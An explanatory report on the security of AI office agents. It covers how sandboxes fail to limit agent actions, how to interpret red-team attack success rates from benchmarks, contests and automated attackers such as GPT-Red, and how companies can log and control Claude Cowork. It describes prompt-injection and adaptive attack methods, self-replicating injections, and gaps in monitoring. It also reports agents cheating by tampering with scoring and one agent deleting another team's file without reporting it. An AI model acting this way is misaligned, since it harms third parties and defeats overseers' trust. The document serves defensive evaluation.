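The most important limit on all these designs is that they confine code, while much of an agent's work happens elsewhere. Anthropic writes, "Isolation limits where Claude's code runs. It doesn't limit what Claude reads or does."

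An agent handling overdue bills from a cloud session might write a program to add up the amounts, email a customer through a connector, and use the screen to mark a bill as paid in the company's accounting software. A faulty program disappears with the sandbox, but the email reaches a real customer and the click changes the company's accounts.

Network isolation has the same gap. Cowork's cloud sandbox can't reach a company's internal network, but Claude also operates a browser on the employee's computer, which uses that computer's connection. A session can therefore open internal dashboards through Claude in Chrome, a use that Anthropic promotes. The sandbox still prevents Claude's code from scanning the network or attacking other machines, but it doesn't stop Claude from changing a record on a page the employee can edit.

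Limits on this kind of action have to come from the account or service the agent uses. For example, Anthropic says an agent with read-only access to a database is suitable for far more tasks than one that can change live records. A mail connector that can create drafts but not send them would give similar protection.

A company can inspect a connector installed on its own computers and lock its version, but the operator of a remote connector can change how it behaves after the company has approved it. Anthropic recommends treating remote connectors from outside its directory as untrusted and testing them with fake data first.

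A separate desktop does more to contain a computer-use agent. Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents runs the agent on a rented cloud PC, which the company can discard if an attacker takes it over. This keeps the agent away from the employee's own files and windows. But if the company signs the agent in to its real mail system, emails the agent sends from the cloud PC still reach their recipients.

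## Red-team tests and how to read their results

A sandboxed agent may still be able to send real emails and change real records, so a buyer needs to know how often attackers can make it do these things. Vendors and researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Published rates for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, range from 0.05% to 33.3%. Both figures can be right because the testers used different attacks and tasks.

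### Expert testers

The oldest method is to give skilled people access to a product and ask them to break it. They might try to make a desktop agent leak a file or send money. They succeed if they find a failure that they can document well enough for the vendor to reproduce.

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) presents eight lessons from the team's work, with case studies. As is typical of expert testing, the case studies show how a system fails but seldom how often. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says people find a diversity of problems, while automated tools help generate examples in larger numbers.

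Red-team results depend on who the testers are, how long they have and what they are allowed to do. OpenAI's outside testers for Operator, for instance, had to avoid causing real harm. Experts who find three flaws in a week might have found more in a month.

### Fixed benchmarks

A benchmark is a prepared set of tasks with a rule for judging each result. Anyone with the set can run it on a new model and compare the score with earlier ones.

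*RiOSWorld*, by Yang, Shao and colleagues, tests computer-use agents on 492 risky tasks in a virtual machine. In 254 of them, the danger comes from the environment, such as a phishing email or a fake login page. In the other 238, it comes from the user, who might ask the agent to publish a code project that contains passwords. The agent gets the request and a screenshot, and can take up to 15 steps.

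RiOSWorld scores each run on intention and completion. For intention, a language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the agent meant to take the risky step. For completion, a fixed rule checks what happened on the machine, for example whether a harmful file reached the download folder. One bad step makes the whole run count as unsafe. Across ten models, the average unsafe rate was 84.93% for intention and 59.64% for completion.

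The gap between intent and completion matters because a clumsy agent can look safe. On the account-fraud tasks, agents intended the risky step in 84.9% of runs but completed it in only 20.5%. A more capable model with the same poor judgement would do more damage. Clumsiness can also make an agent look less safe, as when some agents tried to close a pop-up, missed the button and clicked the advertisement.

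Neither average estimates how often an agent goes wrong in ordinary use. Yang, Shao and colleagues mostly kept tasks that triggered the risk often, and they made some easier because the agents of the time struggled. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also long out of date.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers current models. It isn't limited to agents that operate a screen. The company takes long professional tasks from an existing benchmark called GDPval, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and inserts attacks modelled on ones its researchers have discovered. The attacker's goals include stealing data and planting ransomware. PromptArmor ran all 22 models at medium effort. These are some of the results:

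| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

Grok 4.5 is clearly worse than the rest. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are too close to rank because their margins of error overlap heavily. PromptArmor is a security company that promotes the benchmark by citing its attacks' high success rates, so it has a reason to choose attacks that work. The results can still be accurate, but they show how the agents perform on a hard test rather than in ordinary office use.

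A fixed test set also becomes less informative as models improve. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several of the company's own indirect-injection benchmarks for browsing and developer tools. The data company Appen interprets such scores as a sign that the benchmarks can no longer distinguish between good models, not that anyone has solved indirect injection.

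*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's later results, published on 7 October, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. About 1 in 10,000 direct injections succeeded, compared with 287 in 10,000 indirect ones. The indirect figure is more relevant to users of browser agents, because these agents routinely read text written by strangers.

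### Public attack competitions

In a competition, the organiser offers prizes and lets anyone attack. The security firm Gray Swan has run 19 of these since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results. Contestants don't know which model they are attacking. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a new version for AI agents with $300,000 in prizes.

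Red-team competitions bring in attack strategies that a vendor's staff might not think of. NIST, the US standards agency, calls them a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under adversarial pressure. Its AI centre worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies on a paper based on a large contest in which participants attacked agents.

In Gray Swan's contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models, and 157,308 attempts (2.8%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's contests collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, so these rates don't measure prompt injection alone.

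The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan counts each message, so someone who needs ten messages for one break has a rate of 10%, even though the attack as a whole worked. Contestants also varied widely in skill, and only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke anything. Those who did averaged 133 breaks each. The 2.8% blends people who never succeeded with people who found something that worked and kept using it. The second group matters more to a company worried about a determined attacker.

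Contestants also work within the organiser's scenarios and scoring. A real thief might spend a month on a quiet attack, but contestants have little reason to do so if it earns no prize.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the agent or its defences respond. The best-known test of this approach is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The researchers attacked 12 published defences, using methods chosen to suit each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but most failed against these attacks more than 90% of the time.

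The researchers' automated attacks repeat a loop. A program proposes several candidate attacks, scores how close each came to working and uses the best to update the next round. The researchers ran versions that used a model's internal calculations, reinforcement learning and a search that mutates earlier attempts. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition.

Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text for the model, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. They let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's stock attacks, but both let through more than 95% when the adaptive search was run on the same benchmark. MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, let through 2% of the stock attacks and 96% under the adaptive search.

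Filters did little better. The search got past three of the four, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The test may have given the attacker too much help. The researchers assumed large amounts of computing power, and in some tests the attacker could see a detector's confidence score, which a criminal would not normally get. But the results don't depend entirely on such help. Against MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, the search succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of MELON's design and 95% with it.

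These were mostly academic defences, tested one at a time on models from 2025, so the percentages don't carry over to a current product with several protections. The warning about method still applies: readers can infer almost nothing about new attacks from a low success rate for old ones. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can never prove a defence robust and can at best show that people tried hard to break it and failed.

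### OpenAI's automated attackers

Human testing is slow, so OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI described the process in December 2025:

1. The attacking model proposes an injection, for example in an email that the agent will read.
2. A simulator runs the agent to find out how it would respond.
3. The attacker receives the full trace, meaning the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.
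4. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version.
5. Reinforcement learning rewards attacks that succeed, so the attacker improves over many rounds.
6. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that worked, teaching it to ignore them and carry on with the user's task.

Access to the trace of the agent's reasoning gives the attacker a large advantage. With only a pass or fail result, an attacker can't tell why an attempt failed, whereas the trace might show that the agent noticed a suspicious address. Outsiders never see this reasoning. The attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed.

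The published resignation-letter demonstration shows that such an attack was possible. But OpenAI's post gives no success rate for that attack, or for attacks on the agent before and after retraining, so readers can't tell how much safer Atlas became.

In July 2026, OpenAI gave figures for its next attacker, GPT-Red, an agent trained to discover new prompt injections (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). It learned by playing against a group of defending models, and earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure. The defenders earned a reward for resisting and finishing their original task. Each practice scenario specified what the attacker controlled, such as a web banner or part of a file, and what counted as success.

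In a copy of a published contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite: people succeeded in 100% of a set of scenarios and automated search in 69%. The two comparisons used different people, targets and automated attackers, and Nasr's 100% combines the successes of a large group. Appen cautions against treating 84% to 13% as a general ranking of automated and human attackers. Automated attackers have clearly become much stronger, but there is no good reason yet to stop hiring human red-teamers.

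OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI tested the model in scenarios kept out of GPT-Red's training and checked that it had not become safer merely by refusing more requests. But the 0.05% figure still measures failures against the same attacker that helped train the model, and a different attacker may use different methods.

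*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which agents became easier to hijack after training on more injections. Thousands of successful attacks may be the same attack repeated, so a vendor that advertises how many it has found should also say how many are different.

Automated attackers can still find kinds of attack that a fixed test would miss. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. OpenAI, which saw this only in simulations, compared the injections to a computer worm.

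### How repeated attempts add up

A small rate per attempt can become a large one for an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − *p*. The chance that all of *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

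1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.1% and the attacker makes 100 attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. The attacker therefore has about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Almost 100% |
| 3% | 26.3% | 95.2% | Almost 100% |

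Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 also succeeded about 0.1% of the time. Anthropic reported a rate of 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, well below the formula's 9.5%, even though these attackers could learn from their failures.

The likely reason is that the attempts weren't independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If nine scenarios in ten are immune and attacks on the tenth succeed 1% of the time, the average is still 0.1% per attempt. After 100 attempts, the attacker has a 63.4% chance of success in the weak scenario and none in the others, which averages out at 6.3%. Whenever the success rate varies between scenarios, repeated attempts are less likely to succeed on average than the formula predicts. But a user in the weak scenario faces a much higher risk than the average.

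An attacker who learns from each failure can push the total above the formula's estimate. An attacker who sends the same message 100 times may learn little more than from sending it once, because a model that resisted it the first time will probably resist it again. The formula is a rough guide to scale, and a measured figure for 100 attempts is better when there is one.

If an attacker emails 100,000 people and the attack works on each person's agent 0.1% of the time, the expected number of successes is 100, whether or not the outcomes are independent. A rate that is reassuring to one user may still be attractive to an attacker who can target many people.

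### What zero successes can show

Sometimes testers report no successful attacks. The true rate may still be above zero, just as a coin that lands heads three times may have a tail on the other side. To find the highest rate that fits the result, statisticians ask which value of *p* would produce *n* failures in a row only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If *n* independent trials produce no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Zero successes in 300 trials therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below about 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

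All 720 attack attempts failed in the test of Claude Code's automatic mode that Anthropic commissioned. The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at 3/720, or about 0.42% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 34% chance of succeeding at least once, so even this good result doesn't rule out a real danger.

The 720 attempts may also be weaker evidence than they appear. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If the ten runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent trials than to 720, and the limit rises to about 4%.

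A larger problem is that the rule covers only attacks like those in the test. Heaton reports that Johann Rehberger, the researcher who had earlier found the file-upload weakness in Claude, then designed a targeted attack on automatic mode that worked in roughly 60–80% of a small number of tries. This doesn't conflict with the zero, because the first test did not include this attack, and repeating the old scenarios would not have revealed it.

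### Why vendors' rates can't be ranked

Changing one condition of a test can change the result completely. This happened when prompt sandwiching faced a better attacker, and when attackers got more attempts against Claude Opus 4.7. Two vendors' tests usually differ in several conditions at once.

| Source and target | Attacker | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, direct injections | Attempts | 0.05% |
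| PromptArmor, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks based on the firm's own research | Test cases | 33.3% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1 | GPT-Red, indirect injections | Scenarios | 84% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 adaptive attempts | Targets attacked | 5–6% |
| Gray Swan, 26 models | Public contestants | Messages | 2.8% |

The first two rows are for the same model, but the second rate is more than 600 times the first. OpenAI used direct injections from an attacker the model had trained against, while PromptArmor hid its attacks in long office tasks. Comparing OpenAI's 0.05% with a rival's score on PromptArmor's test would make OpenAI's model look far safer, when most of the difference might come from the tests.

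The number of attempts may appear only in a footnote. PromptArmor labels its results "k=5", which could mean an average over five runs or at least one success in five. A reader has to check which, because an attack with a 10% chance of success per run has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs.

Test results also depend on which safeguards were in place. A test of a model alone leaves out the classifiers, approval prompts and network limits that a product adds. Results from testing the whole product may no longer apply if a customer turns off one of these safeguards. For example, the test of Claude Code's automatic mode provides little information about sessions in which the user skips permission checks.

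A fair comparison therefore needs the same tasks, attacker, number of attempts allowed, safeguards and definition of success for every model. This is easiest when one tester runs them all. PromptArmor's table, for instance, supports the conclusion that Gemini 4 Carbon resisted these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It doesn't show that a Google product is safer than an OpenAI one, since the products have different protections and access.

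### Gray Swan's test of agents that cheat

All the tests described so far involve an attacker, except for some of RiOSWorld's tasks. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, also measures how often agents misbehave on ordinary tasks with no attacker. Gray Swan calls this reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without properly doing the job.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test that runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting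 it. As in the gym booking case, the loss fell on a third party.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The report also mentions Anthropic research from August, which found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This finding gives some support to the headline claim of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Gray Swan's test doesn't measure whether an agent that cuts corners on a storage task would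 also do so with a company's payments.

A low cheating rate also doesn't imply resistance to prompt injection, since an agent may work honestly for its user and still follow instructions in a hostile email. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a company's name is a poor guide to how a particular product will behave.

Cheating can spoil other tests too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that models have searched online for existing solutions and tried to access the scoring code, which can make them look more capable than they are. The institute's use of "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the scenarios are realistic.

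With only 25 scenarios, an average can hide a serious weakness. If a model cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24, its average cheating rate would be 0.8%. A company whose daily work resembled that scenario would have an agent that cheats 20% of the time.

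## What vendor guidance leaves out for organisations

A company that has chosen a model with good test results still has to run it safely on hundreds of employees' computers. Vendors' help articles advise individual users to choose folders carefully, watch the agent and stop it if something looks wrong, but a security team can't watch every screen. The team needs to know which agents are running and on whose authority, set limits that employees can't loosen, and reconstruct what happened in an incident.

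Claude Cowork is a useful test case because its controls for organisations changed so much in 2026. In July an article for the Cloud Security Alliance warned that Cowork activity was missing from Anthropic's audit logs, Compliance API and data exports on every plan. An older Anthropic article confirms that this was once true, but it no longer is. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes how Enterprise customers can retrieve transcripts of Cowork sessions, a feature in beta.

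### An identity for the agent

When an agent works through an employee's account, other systems record its actions as the employee's. If the accounting software shows that Priya marked a bill as paid, nobody can tell from that entry whether she or her agent did it.

NCSC-NZ and its five partner agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. An organisation would keep a registry of approved agents and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Credentials for powerful actions would exist only while the agent needs them.

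Cowork partly separates the agent from its user. Each local session's virtual machine gets a token with reduced rights, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own login. Outside Anthropic's systems, however, the agent often looks like its user. According to Anthropic, Cowork's browser traffic comes from the employee's computer and looks to a website's operator like ordinary traffic from that device. Microsoft's agent workspace goes further by giving the agent a separate Windows account, but on a website the agent still appears under whichever login it uses there.

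Anthropic's engineers have not settled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suspect the answer may be a blend. Inheriting permissions is simple and keeps the agent from exceeding the user's rights, but it also gives the agent all of those rights. A separate identity can have narrower rights and makes the logs clearer. But it is one more account to manage, and an agent that several people share may end up with more access than any one of them has.

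Anthropic calls for common identity standards across the industry and refers readers to NIST's project on AI agent identity and authorization. In May the six agencies still considered the standards for agent security immature. Buyers can't yet rely on a product meeting an agreed standard, so they have to ask how an agent signs in to each service it uses.

### Central settings

Company plans have several controls that individual subscribers lack. Owners can switch Cowork off, disable either browser, or remove auto mode from the employees' menu. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced custom roles, which let companies on Enterprise plans turn Cowork on only for certain teams. On Team plans, Cowork is either on or off for everyone.

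Organisation plans have a stricter default than individual plans for connector tools that change something. Employees can't choose "Always allow" for these tools, so they have to approve them again for each task unless an owner relaxes the rule. Anthropic exempts tools that the connector labels as read-only, but most custom connectors have no such labels, so employees have to approve even harmless searches. This is cautious, but it adds prompts that people may stop reading.

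Enterprise administrators can also use device management software, which controls settings on company computers, to limit which folders employees may connect and to turn off local connectors and desktop extensions. A folder allowlist would stop someone from connecting the payroll folder by mistake, but like Cowork's other folder settings, it doesn't restrict computer use.

Anthropic offers companies no central control over who creates projects, which are workspaces with their own files, instructions and memory. In its guide *Securing Claude Cowork*, the security vendor Harmonic Security found no dedicated switch for scheduled tasks, and Anthropic's current article on company controls doesn't list one. The guide also warns that a role with the "All capabilities" shortcut automatically gains each new capability Anthropic adds, so employees could receive a feature that nobody at the company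 has reviewed.

### What the logs record

Companies can get two detailed records of Cowork activity, which differ in content and timing.

| | Event stream | Compliance API |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Team and Enterprise | Enterprise |
| Delivery | Sent to the company's own log system | The company requests it |
| Default content | Metadata, such as tool names, success and duration | Prompts, responses, tool calls and text results |
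| Storage | The company decides | Six years by default for local sessions |
| Main omissions | Prompt text and tool inputs, unless the company turns them on | Images and Claude's hidden reasoning |

The event stream uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting records of what software does. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, all events that follow from a prompt share an identifier, so an investigator can follow a task from the request to the last click. The stream also records whether a person approved or rejected each action, or whether existing permissions allowed it. In auto mode, it can include the automated check's verdict. If the check can't run, Cowork denies the action.

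Cowork sends no events until an administrator supplies an address for them, and that address can fail without warning when a company starts using cloud sessions. Events from local sessions come from employees' computers, so they can reach a log system inside the company network. Events from cloud sessions come from Anthropic's servers and need an address on the public internet. Anthropic lets the administrator save an address that doesn't qualify, in which case local sessions keep reporting while cloud sessions send nothing. A security team could easily take the missing events to mean nobody is using cloud sessions. Running one harmless cloud task and looking for it in the logs would reveal the problem.

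A company can use device management to add prompts and tool inputs to the event stream, but not for every session. Scheduled cloud tasks and sessions that employees start on the web or a phone send only metadata, whatever the company chooses. The least detailed events therefore come from tasks that people may not be watching.

Transcripts provide much of the detail. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* says they normally become available within minutes. For local sessions, they contain what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". Activity that never reached Anthropic's servers doesn't appear. The API cuts off tool inputs and results after 10,000 bytes by default, but an investigator can request up to about a megabyte.

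Missing images are the bigger problem for a computer-use agent. Suppose Claude marks the wrong bill as paid. The transcript might record where Claude clicked but not the screenshot that led it to click there, so an investigator couldn't tell whether Claude misread the page or was deceived by a hostile one. The accounting software's own log would attribute the change only to the employee. If Claude was working in a browser, Anthropic may have a copy of the screenshot, because its automated safety checks can access the latest one, which Anthropic can keep in its record of the check.

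Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in transcripts, so anyone who can read the archive could find secrets that employees pasted into a task. Local transcripts also expire sooner, after at most 30 days, if a company has turned on Anthropic's HIPAA settings. If an attack were discovered two months later, its local transcripts would be gone.

A search by employee name can also miss sessions. Anthropic's *List remote sessions* distinguishes sessions that belong to a user from those that belong to an agent, and filtering by user excludes the agent's sessions.

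### Why security software couldn't see inside Cowork

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each company computer and monitors programs, files and network connections. It alerts the security team to suspicious patterns and can often stop the program responsible. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why their EDR couldn't monitor activity inside it.

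The virtual machine that Anthropic built to protect the computer from Claude's code also hid that code from the people responsible for the computer. Everything inside the virtual machine appears to endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on the computer as one opaque process. If Claude ran a script that gathered 200 files and tried to send them elsewhere, the software could not observe the script or its steps.

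Anthropic's first remedy was to export event logs. Its engineers said administrators retrieve these after the fact, and conceded that this is "not the same as live monitoring". Anthropic's help article now calls the event stream "real-time". Faster delivery helps, but it doesn't make the stream equivalent to EDR. Cowork records a tool call's result when the call finishes, so an alert about an upload arrives after the file has gone. The events also come from Anthropic's own software, whereas EDR observes the machine independently. The stream also can't stop anything. *Claude Cowork (OpenTelemetry)*, a setup guide from the data-protection company Nightfall, describes the connection as "monitor-only".

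Anthropic has since allowed administrators to run their own EDR sensor inside the virtual machine for local sessions and see its activity on the console they already use. This feature is in beta on macOS and Windows. A buyer could easily miss it, because Anthropic's architecture overview still says EDR cannot inspect the virtual machine.

Cloud sessions didn't solve the problem, because the beta doesn't cover them. When a cloud session opens a local file, the EDR on that computer may record the desktop app reading it, but it can't record what Claude's code then does with the contents on Anthropic's servers. Companies that want computer use have to accept this limitation because they can get it only in the cloud. However, running in the cloud prevents Claude's code from directly attacking the employee's computer, which is one of the dangers EDR is meant to detect.

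Other products let a company's own security software intervene before an agent acts. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* describes a check for agents that companies build in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Before an agent runs a tool, the check compares the tool's name and inputs with the company's policy and allows or blocks the call. CrowdStrike is describing its own product, so this isn't evidence of how many attacks the check stops, but it does show that security software can block actions in advance when the agent's maker lets it check them. Cowork's auto mode also reviews actions in advance, but Anthropic's model, rather than the customer's security software, makes the decision.

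### Reviewing plugins and connectors

Individual users have to judge for themselves whether a plugin is trustworthy. On company plans, owners can make that judgement for the whole organisation. Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* describes private marketplaces where owners distribute plugins they have chosen. Owners can require a plugin, install it by default, offer it as an option or hide it.

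A marketplace may contain skills and plugins that nobody has reviewed. Team plans usually start with publishing set to "Open", so anything one employee submits becomes available to everyone without an owner's approval. An owner has to choose "Requires review" to prevent this.

Enterprise plans add an automatic scan. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* explains that Claude examines each third-party skill or plugin when someone uploads or edits it, and returns one of three results:

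- Pass: the item installs normally.
- Warn: people can use it after acknowledging a caution.
- Fail: Cowork blocks it unless someone with the right permission allows that version.

The scan looks for items built to misuse their access, such as the skill in PromptArmor's demonstration that sent a loan document to an attacker's account. It doesn't cover MCP connectors or anything the company installed before turning the scan on. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data or use its HIPAA settings can't use the scan, so the customers with the strictest data rules have to do this review themselves.

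Besides scanning, NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend that companies keep an approved list of tools and versions and check it regularly. They also advise plain, standardised tool descriptions, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker who writes a convincing description may not need to hide any malicious text.

### Responding to an incident and undoing the damage

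Anthropic advises users who notice something odd to stop the task and report it. A company has more to do, and the six agencies recommend writing and testing procedures to detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent. For a hostile email that has hijacked an employee's agent, the steps might be:

1. Stop the agent's running sessions, since new network settings don't affect them.
2. Disconnect its connectors and change any password or key it could read.
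3. Save the event stream and transcripts before they expire.
4. Check scheduled tasks, saved memory and connected folders for instructions the attacker left behind.
5. Compare the transcripts with the records of the mail, payment and customer systems the agent used.
6. Contact anyone outside the company whom the agent's actions affected.

The Cloud Security Alliance article warns that a prompt injection could create a scheduled task that runs every night until someone finds it. It recommends treating each new scheduled task as a high-priority alert.

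Investigators also need records that the agent couldn't alter. NCSC-NZ and its partners advise running agents where they can't write to the logs, and requiring a person's approval before any log is deleted. Those two rules would have protected the firewall logs in the agencies' scenario.

Recovery depends mostly on the service where the damage happened. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recall an email from a customer's inbox. The agencies recommend being able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. This prevents the agent from repeating the mistake but doesn't undo the changes it has already made.

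They also advise classifying an agent's actions in advance by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval for those with serious effects. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A company can also make some actions reversible, for example by having the agent queue payments for release the next morning so that somebody has time to find a mistake.

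### Tasks that nobody watches

Anthropic tells Cowork users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions. It also promotes scheduled tasks that run in the cloud while the user's computer is off, and acknowledges that users can't monitor these in real time. For these tasks, it advises users to start with simple summaries, keep the tasks away from sensitive files, not let them send messages or make purchases, and review the output after each run.

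Restricting what a scheduled task can do is sound advice because it works even when no one is watching. Reviewing the task's output is a much weaker safeguard. An agent that has read an email containing malicious instructions could write a good summary and also send the mailbox's contents elsewhere, and the user would see only the summary.

People can't reliably monitor agents even when they are present, because agents can work faster than people can follow, as the six agencies point out. For scheduled tasks, a company needs automatic alerts, for instance when a task that normally reads one folder starts calling a mail connector. Metadata may be enough to trigger that alert, but it doesn't show what the email contained.

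### Who is responsible for the agent's actions

Anthropic's safety article makes users responsible for Claude's actions, including messages, purchases, changes to data and computer use. Users are also responsible for complying with the terms of other companies' websites, including any restrictions on automated access. On a strict reading, a user who asked Claude to compare prices in 15 online shops would first have to check 15 sets of terms.

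There is a reasonable argument for leaving responsibility with the user. The user chooses the task, and Anthropic can't know whether the user wanted to send a particular email. A vendor that accepted responsibility for every purchase would probably have to forbid most of them.

The argument is weaker inside a company, where the employee may not have chosen the settings. An owner can make a plugin mandatory, so employees can't remove it, and can let new tasks start in a mode that rarely asks for approval. If that plugin then leaks a customer list, holding the employee responsible doesn't correct the decision that caused the leak. NCSC-NZ and its partners instead want the organisation's policies to define legal accountability and name who owns the risk. For example, a company might make its finance director answerable for an agent that handles invoices, including its permissions and the decision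 to switch it off.

A clause in a help article also doesn't settle what the vendor, the company or the employee owes an outsider, such as the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list.

### Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks only

The six agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also say organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access. Before deploying an agent, an organisation should consider whether a simpler solution would do, or whether it could drop the task altogether. It should then expand the agent's access and autonomy in stages, and reduce them again after failures. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

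Many companies already give these agents wider access. Niemi, who works at the software company Elastic, reports that its engineers use Claude Code and Cowork, and that both can connect to internal systems. Cowork can work with Slack, GitHub and Jira, where software companies keep private discussions, source code and lists of unfixed bugs. Most security teams would consider that material sensitive. Elastic's security team responded by monitoring the agents, but Elastic sells monitoring software, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this.

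Anthropic's engineers write that they routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have rejected outright a year earlier. They argue that companies lose more by not using agents as the agents become more capable, so a company should limit the possible damage and then deploy them. Anthropic also supports health data in local Cowork sessions. If an Enterprise customer applies the HIPAA settings, its agreement with Anthropic on handling health information covers those sessions.

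The agencies' advice is arguably too strict because "sensitive" could describe almost every useful office task. Nearly all of them involve a customer's name, a price or an unpublished plan, so a company that followed the rule literally would have little left to automate. The rule also fits awkwardly with the document's recommendation of human approval for high-stakes actions, since a company that kept to low-risk tasks would seldom need such approval. A strict ban may also drive employees to use agents through personal accounts, where the company can't control the settings or see the logs.

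Anthropic and Elastic are unusual in having specialists who can build containment and read the logs. Anthropic also profits when other companies adopt agents. The agencies wrote partly for operators of critical infrastructure, where one wrong command could interrupt a public service, and they presented their caution as temporary.

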